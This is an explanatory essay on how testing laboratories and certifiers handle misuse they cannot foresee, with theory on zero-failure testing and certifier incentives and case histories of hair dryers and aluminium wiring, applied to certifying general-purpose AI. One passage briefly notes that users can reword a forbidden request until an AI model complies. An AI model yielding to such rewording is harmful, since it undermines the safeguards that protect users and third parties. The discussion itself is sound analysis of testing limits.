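# What testing laboratories learned about certifying products whose misuse they cannot foresee

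## What certifiers promise and how they treat misuse

Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements, and the certifier is the body that issues it. Rawie (1980), in *Economics of the Product Certification Industry*, a report for the US National Bureau of Standards, reported that 100 or more American organisations ran certification programmes, for goods ranging from boilers and home appliances to granite monuments. Building inspectors, insurers and shoppers rely on these statements because few of them could test the products themselves.

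A laboratory might test a household stepladder by opening it fully on a level floor, loading the steps with known weights and recording whether anything bends. A buyer might then stand the ladder half open on a wet lawn and climb to the very top to clear a gutter. The buyer could break a leg even though the laboratory's result is correct. Even for the tested use, the evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Rawie pointed out, certification of a model does not prove that anyone ever tested a particular unit of it. Yet the mark often implies broad approval of the product on a matter such as safety, which goes well beyond what the test showed.

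Certifiers have faced this gap for more than a century. Anyone who wants to certify general-purpose AI now faces a wider form of it. General-purpose AI means a model that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products.

### Who writes, tests, certifies, accredits and pays

Committees of two federations of national standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write the requirements for much of the world's trade. A testing laboratory measures the product against the written standard, and a certifier reads the results and decides whether to issue a certificate. An accreditor formally checks that both are competent and impartial. In April 2026, the International Accreditation Service in California accredited the Indian arm of Bureau Veritas to certify management systems, subject to periodic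 assessments over a four-year cycle (IAS, 2026). *AI Certification*, which Kuch and Kirmes wrote from inside Germany's national accreditation body, explains that accreditors in Europe hold their authority from governments.

Another, less visible party, the scheme owner, sets the rules of a certification programme, such as which tests apply, how often the certifier must come back, and what happens to a maker who cheats. The owner can be a government, a trade association, or the certifier itself.

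Writing standards, testing products and certifying them are separate jobs, but one organisation often does several of them. Rawie found that many certifiers wrote the standards they certified against, and that two of the best known, Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual, would test and certify products that no written standard covered. This helps makers of new products, who need not wait for a committee to write a standard, but it also lets the certifier choose its own criteria.

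The maker normally pays for the certificate. The buyer relies on the mark but usually has no contract with the certifier and no say in which one the maker picks.

### UL, the ISO certifiers and the drug laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories, now UL, began with fire insurers, who had sent William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, Merrill then set up a laboratory above a fire patrol station with two employees and $350 of equipment, ran its first test on March 24, 1894, and incorporated it as Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901. Two insurance groups, the Chicago Underwriters Association and the Western Insurance Union, put up the money, according to *About Us* from ULSE, UL's standards-writing arm.

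Insurers backed UL from its first year, as did some electrical equipment manufacturers, according to the authorised company history, UL's *Engineering Progress* (2016). Insurers pay when a building burns, so they have a reason to want strict tests, while manufacturers want their products to pass.

UL was a nonprofit throughout the twentieth century. In 2012 it moved testing and certification into a for-profit company. Since 2022 it has consisted of two nonprofits, UL Research Institutes and UL Standards & Engagement, and a for-profit company, UL Solutions, which does the testing and certification. UL Solutions has a nonprofit parent and has traded on the New York Stock Exchange since April 2024.

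ISO publishes standards written by its committees, but it does not certify anyone. Private firms such as Bureau Veritas compete to assess companies and products against those standards, so an "ISO certificate" is a private firm's judgement that its client meets the standard.

Drug testing laboratories do not certify drugs. A drug's maker uses its own laboratories or hires outside ones to do animal toxicity studies, chemical analyses and the measurements that clinical trials need. The maker pays the laboratory, as in the other two systems, but here a public regulator with its own scientists and legal powers uses the results to decide whether the company may sell the drug and for which purposes. In the United States, this regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

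### How standards writers deal with misuse

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a manual for people who draft standards, better known as Guide 51, defines the basic terms. Intended use is "use in accordance with information provided with a product or system" or, where the supplier gives no such information, use that follows "generally understood patterns of usage". Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", including that of children, elderly people and people with disabilities.

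Standing on the top of a stepladder is reasonably foreseeable misuse, and so is leaning it, folded, against a wall. A use is unforeseen if neither the standard nor the tests covered it when the certifier issued the certificate. For example, a household might bolt an electric winch to the top step and haul furniture up to a balcony.

ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, has nearly the same pair of definitions. It bases intended use on the manufacturer's specifications, instructions and information, and its definition of misuse differs from Guide 51's mainly in using "manufacturer" instead of "supplier". The entry for *reasonably foreseeable misuse* in the glossary of the Serbian standards institute (ISS) has two notes: users include professionals as well as lay people, and misuse can be intentional. Under the second note, a manufacturer cannot dismiss a misuse merely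 because the user knew better.

There is a limit to the misuse a committee must consider, but the definitions do not settle where it may stop looking. Johner Institute, which advises device makers, contrasts foreseeable misuse with "abnormal use", which includes sabotage, gross negligence and deliberate disregard of safety information. Its example is a hospital technician who switches off a respirator's alarms because they keep going off, though anyone who has spent a night on a ward might call that readily predictable. Agarwal, who writes for device manufacturers, concedes that it is hard in practice to work out what counts as reasonable or readily predictable, and adds that the answer can differ between countries' markets.

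Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, the drafters first identify the likely users and uses, then estimate the severity and probability of harm from each hazard. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event happens, and how far people can then avoid or limit the harm.

The guide gives no formula, but the simplest version multiplies the parts. Take the risk that a stepladder tips because the user reaches too far to one side, and suppose (the figures are invented) that an owner climbs it 200 times over its life, that it tips once in 10,000 climbs, and that half the people on a tipping ladder fail to jump clear. The expected number of injuries per ladder is then

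200 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 = 0.01,

or one injury for every hundred ladders sold. The drafters set that beside the severity, which might be anything from a sprained wrist to a fatal blow to the head, and ask whether the risk is tolerable. "Tolerable" is a social judgement: the level of risk that people accept in a given context on the current values of society.

If the answer is no, they reduce the risk and go round again. Guide 51 fixes the order in which they must try the remedies:

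1. **Design.** Set the feet wider apart, fit braces that lock as the ladder opens, shape the top so that nobody can stand on it.
2. **Guards and protective devices.** Add a rail around the upper platform.
3. **Information.** Print a warning against standing on the top step.

The reason for this order is that features built into a product tend to keep working, whereas even well-designed guards can fail or be bypassed, and users may never follow the instructions. A warning is no substitute for a design change that the maker could reasonably have made. The drafters must also check that a fix does not create an intolerable risk of its own. A wider ladder, for example, is heavier to carry downstairs. If the wider feet halve the rate of tipping, the injury rate calculated above falls to one per two hundred ladders.

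The method is sensible, but it counts only what is on the list it starts from. The furniture winch adds nothing to the sum, however many people build one, because nobody listed it. ISO/IEC Guide 51 acknowledges this limit. It says the public misunderstands "safe" as protection from all hazards, when the word properly means protection from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm. It advises drafters to avoid the word where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

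Committees are supposed to lengthen the list by collecting accident data, recall histories, studies of human behaviour and reports from users, and by considering how the product might develop. This ought to work well for stepladders, which have decades of recorded falls. A new kind of product has no such record, and the guide warns that the absence of an incident history does not necessarily imply a low risk.

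### What a product certifier takes on

ISO/IEC 17065, *Conformity assessment* (2012), sets the rules for certifiers. Accreditors use it to judge bodies that certify products, processes or services.

A certificate's scope limits what the certifier promises. It identifies the product, the scheme, and the standard with its date of publication. The scope includes particular uses and hazards only if that edition of the standard does, so if the 2012 edition of a ladder standard has no test for wet grass, a certificate to that edition does not cover use on wet grass. The maker has to keep its advertising within the scope.

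The non-discrimination section of ISO/IEC (2012) requires a certifier to confine its requirements, evaluation, decision and surveillance to matters specifically related to the scope of certification. This protects applicants from arbitrary demands, but it also seems to mean that a certifier who thinks of a dangerous misuse that the product standard does not cover cannot add a test and fail the product on it. The certifier has to get the standard or the scheme changed, which is quick if it owns the scheme and may be slow if a committee does.

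Surveillance is the checking a certifier does after it has issued a certificate. IAS's *Understanding ISO/IEC 17065:2013* (2023), a course handbook for certifiers and their assessors, describes how the amount varies by scheme. In the least demanding schemes, the certifier tests some samples and vouches only for those, so the maker cannot describe later units as certified. In more demanding schemes, the certifier periodically takes new samples from the factory, shops or both, and may also audit the factory's quality system. Samples from shops show how transport and storage have affected the product, but by then customers have already bought it. Periodic surveillance is compulsory if the maker puts a certification mark on the product.

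These checks compare later units with the original requirements. They can catch a factory that has switched to thinner aluminium, but they will not reveal that customers have started bolting winches to the top step. Certifiers have to learn about such misuse some other way. Makers must keep a record of complaints that bear on compliance and show it to the certifier on request, and the certifier must consider new information about compliance that reaches it after certification. A complaint about a use outside the standard may not fall under either duty. Confidentiality further limits the flow of information, because ISO/IEC 17065 requires certifiers to keep what they learn about a client confidential, even when it comes from a complainant or a regulator, unless the law or the contract allows them to release it.

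Certifiers are stricter about changes to the product. The maker must promptly tell the certifier about any change that may affect compliance, including changes to the product or how it is made. The certifier then reviews the change. According to IAS, this can mean repeating the evaluation, review and decision, and the certifier must justify any step it skips. If the product no longer complies, the certifier can increase surveillance, narrow the scope of the certificate, or suspend or withdraw it. The arrangement depends on changes coming one at a time, slowly enough for a person to review, and on the maker knowing which ones matter.

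The rules on impartiality are long, perhaps because they still let the maker pay the certifier. A certifier may not design, make, install or distribute what it certifies, or sell advice to the clients whose products it judges. Whoever makes the final decision must not have taken part in the evaluation. The certifier also needs a standing mechanism, often a committee, in which no single interest predominates. If top management ignores the committee's input, the committee may go to the authorities or the accreditor. On request, the certifier must describe how it gets its money and give general information about its fees. IAS lists self-interest first among the risks to impartiality, and gives as examples overdependence on a client's fees and fear of losing the client. These safeguards manage the conflict of interest and make parts of it visible, but judging whether they are enough requires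 evidence on how certifiers behave.

Liability takes up little of ISO/IEC 17065 by comparison. A certifier must be a legal entity that can be held responsible for its work, and it must have "adequate arrangements", such as insurance or reserves, to cover its liabilities. The standard does not specify an amount. For example, *Organisation, Structure, Liability & Financing* describes how Bureau Veritas, a large certifier, evaluates the risks of its certification work and has its legal department check that insurance is in place. The principles annexed to the standard make the client responsible for meeting the requirements and the certifier responsible for gathering enough objective evidence to support its decision.

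### A product, an organisation or a labelled use

A product certificate applies to a product and a management-system certificate to an organisation, but people often confuse the two. Suppose the stepladder's maker holds a certificate to ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. An auditor has checked that the firm has procedures for reviewing designs, training staff and handling complaints, and that it follows them. The auditor has not load-tested a ladder, so the certificate contains no direct finding about one. It may still be decent evidence that the firm will notice when something goes wrong, which has some value against unforeseen use. IAS observes that product certification can also expose a certifier to much more liability than testing, inspection or management-system certification.

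A regulator approves a drug for a specific use, after judging whether the evidence supports giving it at a particular dose to particular patients for a particular condition. The approved label records that use. A doctor may still prescribe the drug for a purpose, patient group or dose that the label does not cover. This off-label use is generally lawful in the United States and often good medicine, so it should not be classed with misuse such as standing on top of a ladder. Guide 51 requires drafters to consider what people will do against the instructions, whereas drug approval covers uses that somebody has studied and leaves other uses largely to the doctor's judgement. Unlike a private certifier, the regulator can also order a label change or further studies, or take the drug off the market.

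All three arrangements are hard to apply to general-purpose AI. It has no single intended use, so a committee has no obvious place to start listing misuses and a regulator has no short list of uses to put on a label. Developers change their models often, and each change could require a new review. Some users also deliberately try to make a model do harm, which is closer to the "abnormal use" that device makers set aside than to a slip on a ladder. Certifying the developer's management system avoids some of these problems but assesses the model less directly. Kuch and Kirmes think that existing certification procedures are adequate for AI but that agreed measurements are missing, such as a threshold for calling a model robust. For complex models whose behaviour is hard to predict, they regard the management-system certificate as the only available basis for trust.

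## What theory says a passed test and a paid certifier can show

Anyone who relies on a certificate relies on a test that found no failure and trusts that the certifier reported the result honestly despite being paid by the maker. Statistics can quantify how much a passed test shows, while economics can describe, far less exactly, when a certifier is likely to report honestly.

### How much a clean record proves

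Suppose a laboratory runs n trials of a product and none fails. Let r be the true failure rate, the share of uses in which the product fails. Each trial passes with probability 1 − r, so if the trials are independent, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − r)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any r so high that a perfect record would turn up less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives solves

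(1 − r)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so

r ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They applied it to published series of appendix and gall bladder operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel, and got upper limits on the risk of between 0.4% and 12%, depending on the study.

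After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If customers then use the product a million times, the record is compatible with up to about 1,000 failures. To lower the limit to one failure in a million uses, a laboratory would need 3 million clean trials.

The limit is a worst case, and people can misuse it by treating it as an estimate. A small series of operations has a high limit because it contains little information, and Eypasch and colleagues note that this does not make the operation itself more dangerous. A best guess requires a prior, a view of which failure rates were plausible before the test. After 3,000 clean tests, two standard priors for complete ignorance, the flat prior and the Jeffreys prior, give expected totals of about 333 and 167 failures per million uses. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends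 basing the prior on real knowledge, and warns that deliberately cautious figures can backfire when later decisions rely on them.

Combining limits makes this worse, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a stepladder has two independent braces, either of which would hold it, and each passes 300 tests. The 95% upper limit on each brace's failure rate is 1%, and multiplying the two limits gives one double failure in 10,000 uses. But if both braces failed 1% of the time, both would pass every test only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so the combined figure is much more pessimistic than a 95% limit.

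### Uses that the tests did not sample

The derivation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. A laboratory that loads a ladder 3,000 times on a level floor has sampled level floors, and if it used the same ladder each time, it has learned little about the rest of the batch. Let u be the share of real uses that resemble nothing in the tests, and f the failure rate in those uses. The overall failure rate is then

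(1 − u) × r + u × f.

Further tests of the same kind tighten the limit on r but do not change the second term. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of uses fall outside the tests and a fifth of those end in failure. These failures would add 2,000 per million uses, twice the maximum total that the clean record seemed to imply. Another 3 million tests on the level floor would not reduce that number. The laboratory also cannot estimate u and f, because it would first have to think of the uses its tests leave out.

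The rule also assumes that users run into failures only by chance. That is reasonable for a ladder, but not for a padlock or for an AI model whose users can reword a forbidden request until the model complies. If one input in 100,000 makes a product fail, a laboratory that tries 3,000 inputs at random has a 97% chance of seeing no failures. A user who tries 100,000 at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a user who learns from near misses will probably find one sooner. That user can then repeat the failure at will and publish the method, after which the one-in-100,000 rate no longer describes how often the product fails in use. A laboratory can hire people to attack the product, but if they find no failure, the result shows only that those people did not find one with that budget.

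### When honesty pays

The usual argument for trusting a certifier paid by the maker is that the certifier needs to protect its reputation. *Intermediaries Revisited* reports that legal scholars have mostly assumed this is true of certifiers who stay in business for years, and have given little attention to how certification markets operate outside credit rating.

The argument fits in one line. Let g be what the certifier gains from leniency, p the chance that buyers find out, and V the present value of the future profits it would then lose. Honesty pays when

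g < pV.

This simplified illustration treats the certifier as a single decision-maker who cares only about money, and it assumes that exposure would cost the certifier all its future business, V. If passing a doubtful product keeps a client worth $200,000, and V is $5 million, honesty pays only if the probability of exposure, p, is above 200,000/5,000,000, or 4%.

A certifier can profit from unreliable testing without taking a bribe. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, describes a German laboratory that carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease, apparently to save money. In January 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle.

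Several things have to happen before buyers punish a certifier, so p may not reach four per cent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leniency leads to visible harm, a 50% chance that investigators trace the harm to the defect, and a 30% chance that buyers then blame the certifier. Multiplying these gives p = 3%, so pV is $150,000 and leniency is profitable.

When harm appears late, p falls further. By the time a part fails in its tenth year, the owner may have repaired it twice, the test records may be lost, and there will be other plausible causes. Delay also makes the penalty smaller in today's money. At a discount rate of 8%, a $5 million loss ten years away is worth about $2.3 million now, so the p needed to keep the certifier honest rises from 4% to about 8.6%.

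Harm from a use outside the scope lowers p most of all. When the furniture winch pulls a stepladder over, the certifier can truthfully reply that it never vouched for use with winches. Some buyers may still blame it because they read the mark as a general approval, but the certifier avoids most of the penalty. Reputation therefore gives a certifier a reason to keep its statements true within the scope, but very little reason to widen the scope. Investigating an odd use costs money and may annoy the client, and few buyers will ever find out if the certifier doesn't do it.

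### What the formal models assume

In Strausz's model a new maker arrives in each period with one product, whose quality lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Only the maker knows the quality until buyers have used the product. Without certification, buyers pay the average, 1/2, for everything. A certifier can measure quality exactly at a cost c and charges a fee F for an honest certificate, but it can also sell a false top grade. Buyers who catch one false certificate never trust that certifier again. After some rearrangement, the condition for honesty is

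λ(1 − F) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − 2F)(F − c).

The left side is the gain from cheating, which is the bribe, 1 − F, times λ, the fraction of its value that reaches the certifier (covert payments tend to be wasteful). On the right side, 1 − 2F is the share of makers who apply, F − c is the profit on each, and δ/(1 − δ) adds up all future periods, where δ is today's value of a dollar next period. The condition is g ≤ pV with p = 1, because buyers in the model always discover a false certificate after using the product.

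Honesty can require a certifier to charge more than a monopolist would choose for profit alone. If testing is free and λ is 1, a monopolist would charge 0.25, but honesty is easiest to sustain at about 0.29. A higher fee leaves better products uncertified. Uncertified products then sell for more, so their makers would pay less for a false grade. Competition makes honesty harder to sustain, because rivals who split the future business each have less to lose. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly.

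He also suggests that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which separated auditing from consulting in the United States, could make capture more likely by cutting auditors' future profits. The same argument would apply to the rule in ISO/IEC 17065 against selling advice to clients. However, consulting contracts are a convenient way to pay a bribe. Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's false accounts, allegedly received lucrative ones. Banning them lowers g as well as V, and whether the ban makes capture less likely depends on which falls further.

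Even a certifier that never lies may tell buyers very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a monopoly certifier that can choose what to disclose. In a class of markets, its most profitable policy is to reveal only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. A toy case shows how this might work. Products are worth anything from $0 to $100, and buyers assume that an unmarked product is worthless. If the certifier marks everything, buyers learn nothing from the mark and pay the average of $50 for a marked product, so every maker will pay almost $50 to have it.

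Real pass marks are more informative than that, but they still hide the margin by which a product passed. *Coarse Grades* observes that pass/fail certifiers such as UL typically keep the exact test results confidential. A ladder that barely holds the test load gets the same mark as one that would hold three times as much, although the stronger ladder is more likely to survive a use that nobody tested. Coarse marks can still be useful, since Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, find that less precise disclosure can reduce the threat of capture by limiting the bribes that are feasible. When makers choose their products' quality, a certifier also gives them a reason to raise it, though Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that quality stays below the level that fully informed buyers would get.

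Competition looks better in Lizzeri's model than in Strausz's, since rival certifiers may end up disclosing everything. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) complicates this by letting the client choose among verdicts. In its model, a rating agency receives an imperfect signal about a bond and proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants that rating published. Some investors understand the agency's incentives, while others take ratings at face value.

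The agency inflates its ratings whenever the fee exceeds the expected loss of reputation, which is the same comparison of g with pV. Inflation is more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and failures are rarer, and more likely for large or repeat clients. The paper assumes that once a bond defaults, investors can tell perfectly whether the agency lied, and calls this assumption somewhat extreme. It would be more extreme for consumer products, because a default is a public event with a date and a product failure may not be.

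Shopping for a certifier does damage even when every agency is honest. Suppose an honest test wrongly passes a bad product 10% of the time. If the maker tries two independent laboratories and can hide any failures, the chance of at least one pass is 19%. With five laboratories it is 41%. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, one truthful agency serves the market better than two truthful ones for this reason. If agencies inflate their ratings under either structure, two are no better than one and may be worse because of their running costs. Two truthful agencies are still better than one that inflates, so the result does not support monopoly in general.

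They propose making issuers pay in advance, whatever the verdict, and publishing every rating ordered. They also propose outside oversight of methods, because an agency that has already been paid has little reason to spend the money on accuracy. Product certifiers would need some further safeguards. If a certifier also earns a yearly fee for each certificate in force, failing a product still costs it money even when the maker paid for the test in advance. And where certifiers write their own criteria, as Rawie found that many did, a maker can shop for a convenient standard as well as a favorable verdict.

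Some economists doubt that payment by the seller is the problem. Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, present a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay for them. Stahl and Strausz (2009), in *Certification and Exchange in Vertically Concentrated Markets*, drew on a case study of parts purchasing in the car industry and found that certification does more good when the seller buys it than when the buyer does. Car companies are much more skeptical customers than trusting investors are, so the result may apply less to shoppers in a hardware store. Finding out how lenient paid certifiers are in practice requires measurement.

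### Liability, regulation and firms that cannot pay

Courts can raise the cost of carelessness by making firms pay for the harm they cause. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has worked out when this controls risk better than rules that a firm must satisfy in advance.

In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a firm picks a level of spending on care, x, which lowers the probability of an accident, a(x), that would do harm h. Society wants the firm to minimise x + a(x)h. But if victims sue only with probability q, and the firm has assets of only y, it will instead minimise

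x + a(x) × q × min(h, y).

The firm takes too little care whenever q is below 1 or y is below h. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a party with $30,000 in assets that could do $100,000 of harm but treats the harm as if it were $30,000. Suppose a $500 guard would cut the chance of this accident by one percentage point. The guard is worth fitting because it prevents $1,000 of expected harm, but the firm leaves it off because it saves the firm only $300 in expected liability, or $150 if half the victims never sue.

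*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that courts could in principle correct for missing lawsuits by raising damages to h/q. If half the victims sue, each would receive double. Higher damages make no difference to a firm that could not pay the original amount. Poor firms may also go without insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards the $70,000 that the firm would never have had to pay. Insured firms take proper care only if the insurer can observe their precautions, which is easier with a safety device than with staff training. UL's early backers were in the easier position because a laboratory could examine wiring and appliances for them. Given these problems, the ISO/IEC 17065 requirement for insurance or reserves looks weak, since it does not state an amount.

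Regulation avoids both problems, since a firm must meet the standard whether or not anyone could sue it. But a regulator that cannot see how much harm each firm might do has to set one standard for the average, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability works better where firms know their own risks and can pay for the harm they cause. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) also considers administrative cost. The liability system runs only when harm occurs, but it is then expensive, and by some of the estimates Shavell cites, it uses up a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Often the best policy is to combine the two and set a looser standard than regulation alone would need, because liability pushes the riskier firms beyond it. But if firms are poor enough or lawsuits rare enough, liability adds nothing.

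A certifier can be a defendant too, and the reputation condition then gains a term:

g < pV + s × min(D, A),

where s is the chance of a successful suit, D the damages and A the certifier's assets. Take the certifier from the earlier example, with pV at $150,000 and g at $200,000. Let s be 1% and D $50 million. With $8 million in assets, the certifier faces an expected loss of $80,000 from lawsuits, which brings the right side to $230,000 and makes honesty pay. With $4 million in assets the right side is only $190,000, and leniency pays. The size of s depends on whether courts hold certifiers liable at all.

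Unforeseen use fits poorly into this framework, because each firm in the basic model knows how much harm it could do. When neither the firm nor the regulator has thought of a use, the regulator cannot write a rule for it and the firm cannot take precautions against it. Liability still has an advantage over regulation because it draws on what victims know about how they were harmed, and victims learn about a new misuse before anyone else. The prospect of paying damages may also persuade a firm to look for misuses it has not yet thought of.

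### The numbers that theory does not supply

None of these models estimates p. Strausz sets it at 1, and Bolton and colleagues assume perfect detection after a default. Known scandals cannot be used to estimate it either, because they exclude the cases that nobody caught. Strausz takes the small number of documented cases as a sign that certifiers generally resist capture. That may be right, but there would also be few documented cases if many certifiers were lenient and p was very low.

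The other missing quantity is u × f, the harm from uses outside the tests. It probably differs enormously between a stepladder and a drug. Testing inside the scope cannot reveal it, so the only way to estimate it is to follow products after sale and record what happens to the people who use them.

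## Case histories from electrical and fire testing

Public agencies have kept records of this kind for a few products. The records show how certifiers learned of a misuse, how long the remedy took and, in one case, roughly how many lives it saved.

### Hair dryers in the bath

UL tested household hair dryers against its own standard, UL 859. In most dryers a fan blows air over a bare wire that carries mains current, which is safe while the wire stays dry. But some people used the dryer in the bath, and others left it plugged in where a child could pull it into the water. A plugged-in dryer can electrify the water even when it is switched off. In the early 1980s hair dryers electrocuted about 18 Americans a year, mostly in bathtubs, according to a 1996 account by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

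CPSC, which collects injury reports, told UL about the deaths. In response, UL required a permanent label that began "Danger" and warned of electrocution. The two organizations announced the requirement in a joint press release in March 1982 (CPSC 1982). (The 1996 account dates a compulsory pictorial warning to March 1980.) Guide 51 ranks warnings last among ways to reduce risk, but UL started with one here, probably because a label is cheap and needs no new technology.

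The deaths continued, so from October 1987 UL required a new dryer to protect the user if the dryer fell into water while switched off. This covered a dryer knocked off a shelf but not one in use. CPSC staff studied how small children behave and estimated that about eight children under ten would still die each year. From January 1991, UL required protection whether the dryer was on or off.

The protection is in the large block-shaped plug, which detects current leaking out of the normal circuit and cuts the power in a fraction of a second. Similar devices already existed for household wiring. CPSC, the public agency that reported the misuse, says its research showed that one could be made small enough for a hair dryer and that a manufacturer developed the idea.

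CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011) gives the reported deaths from dryers in contact with water:

| Period | Protection required in new dryers | Deaths | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–86 | None | 110 | 15.7 |
| 1987–90 | Switch off, from October 1987 | 39 | 9.75 |
| 1991–97 | Switch on or off | 12 | 1.7 |
| 1998–2007 | Switch on or off | 3 | 0.3 |

Something else might have caused the fall. *The impact of immersion protection requirements on hair dryer electrocutions* (2012) tested this with an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a change with the trend after it. The study used annual deaths from 1980 to 2007 and a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of rare events. In its simplest form, such a model is

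ln(deaths / dryers in use) = a + b × P + c × G,

where P measures how far the new requirements had taken effect and G is the number of homes with protective circuit interrupters in their wiring. The study controlled for both the number of dryers and the number of such homes. The second control matters because those interrupters would have saved some people even if dryers had never changed.

The requirements cut the death rate by an estimated 96.6% (95% interval, 90.8% to 98.8%) and prevented about 280 deaths between 1987 and 2007. The estimate of 280 is plausible because adding the 54 people who did die gives 334 deaths over 21 years, or about 16 a year, which is close to the average before 1987. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot rule out other changes in bathroom habits, but it is hard to think of one that would remove nearly all the deaths.

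Even then, the requirement did not cover every dryer. UL had a separate standard for dryers meant for trained salon staff, and it did not require the same protection until 1994. Some firms sold unprotected dryers that they said were for professionals only. In 2002, CPSC staff warned manufacturers and importers that the staff would treat such a dryer as defective if consumers could buy it. Between 1991 and 2010 there were 30 recalls of dryers without the protection. Under the federal rule of 2011, any hand-supported dryer without it became a substantial product hazard, whatever use the maker intended. By then more than 95% of dryers on sale met UL's standards, so the rule mainly made it easier for the government to act against the rest.

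### Aluminium house wiring

When a hair dryer in a bath kills someone, the cause is easy to recognise. Problems with aluminium wiring were harder to trace because they began inside walls, at the joints between UL-approved products.

UL first labelled aluminium conductors in 1946. *Hazard Assessment of Aluminum Electrical Wiring in Residential Use* (Bunten, Donaldson and McDowell, 1974) reports that UL examined aluminium building wire and connectors in the early 1950s, expecting the industry to grow, and that in 1957 it invited manufacturers to submit the type of cable used in houses. Based on this early work, UL accepted nearly all ordinary switches and outlets for use with either copper or aluminium.

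Builders used little aluminium cable until copper became expensive. Manufacturers made about 23 million metres of it in house-wiring sizes from 1960 through 1965, and about 737 million from 1966 through 1971. The price of copper also led makers of switches and outlets to replace brass screws and plates with plated steel. Later tests at the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, indicated that zinc-plated steel and aluminium were a bad combination. UL's early research therefore covered a period when houses contained little aluminium wiring, before the switch to plated steel.

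Electricians connected the new aluminium wire much as they had connected copper, sometimes carelessly. The National Bureau of Standards' *Aluminum Branch Circuit Wiring in Residences* (1975) explains why this could be dangerous. Aluminium expands a good deal when it warms, and it slowly deforms, or creeps, under pressure. Its surface also forms a hard, insulating oxide, so a connection works only if the screw presses hard enough to break through it.

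The bureau found a seasonal explanation most convincing. Over a winter, the wire under the screw creeps and the pressure falls. In summer, an air conditioner draws a heavy current, which heats the joint and makes the wire creep faster. When the weather cools and the load stops, the wire contracts and may be completely loose. Oxide then builds up and raises the resistance, so the next heavy load produces more heat. With a steel screw, the bureau's staff could make a loose, disturbed joint glow at only 10 to 15 amps, which is within the normal load of a household circuit. Copper could glow this way too, so the wire was only part of the problem.

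By 1968 UL was receiving reports of trouble with aluminium wiring in use. It surveyed contractors and inspectors with a manufacturers' association in 1969 and began testing connections at household outlets in May 1971. That September it withdrew the old aluminium-copper marking from new devices unless they passed a new test programme. It certified the first redesigned device, marked CO/ALR, in June 1972 and the first wire made to revised specifications that September. Some local officials acted faster, and by January 1971 at least ten jurisdictions in Orange County, California, had banned connecting aluminium wire directly to ordinary household devices.

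These changes did not make the wiring already installed in 1.5 to 2 million homes any safer. In April 1974 two people died in a house fire in Hampton Bays, New York, which fire officials attributed to an overheated aluminium connection at an outlet. CPSC later sued 26 manufacturers, asking a court to make them warn residents and repair the wiring, and then told Congress that the judicial process was too slow given the danger.

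Bunten and colleagues used fire investigations, surveys and inspectors' reports to try to estimate the danger of aluminium wiring, but concluded that no existing data could support a reliable estimate. The data also could not show that the wiring was safe. Many electrical failures were never recorded, and the records often omitted how many similar homes had had no trouble. CPSC ended the project before the researchers could collect better data.

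A later survey by the Franklin Research Institute, described in CPSC's *Repairing Aluminum Wiring* (2011), compared homes wired with aluminium and copper. Aluminium-wired homes built before 1972 were 55 times more likely to have at least one outlet connection in "fire hazard conditions", meaning that the cover-plate screws had reached 149°C, the outlet gave off sparks, or material around it had charred. These are warning signs, so the figure does not mean 55 times as many fires. The survey also left out joints elsewhere in the house and homes built after 1972, so it cannot be used to judge how well UL's new requirements worked.

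UL told the National Bureau of Standards that it had tested many of the redesigned devices for about two years without a failure, and the bureau had little doubt that fitting them to old wire would make a house safer. But by 2011 CPSC was calling them an incomplete repair at best. Some had failed in laboratory tests with old aluminium wire under simulated normal use, and there were none for certain fixed appliances and light fittings.

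### The 1995 connector dispute

In February 1995 Ideal Industries began selling the Twister, a plastic cap that screws over the ends of an aluminium and a copper wire to join them. UL had listed it after tests to UL 486C, its standard for such connectors. Federal staff objected because earlier twist-on connectors had overheated in aluminium-wired homes.

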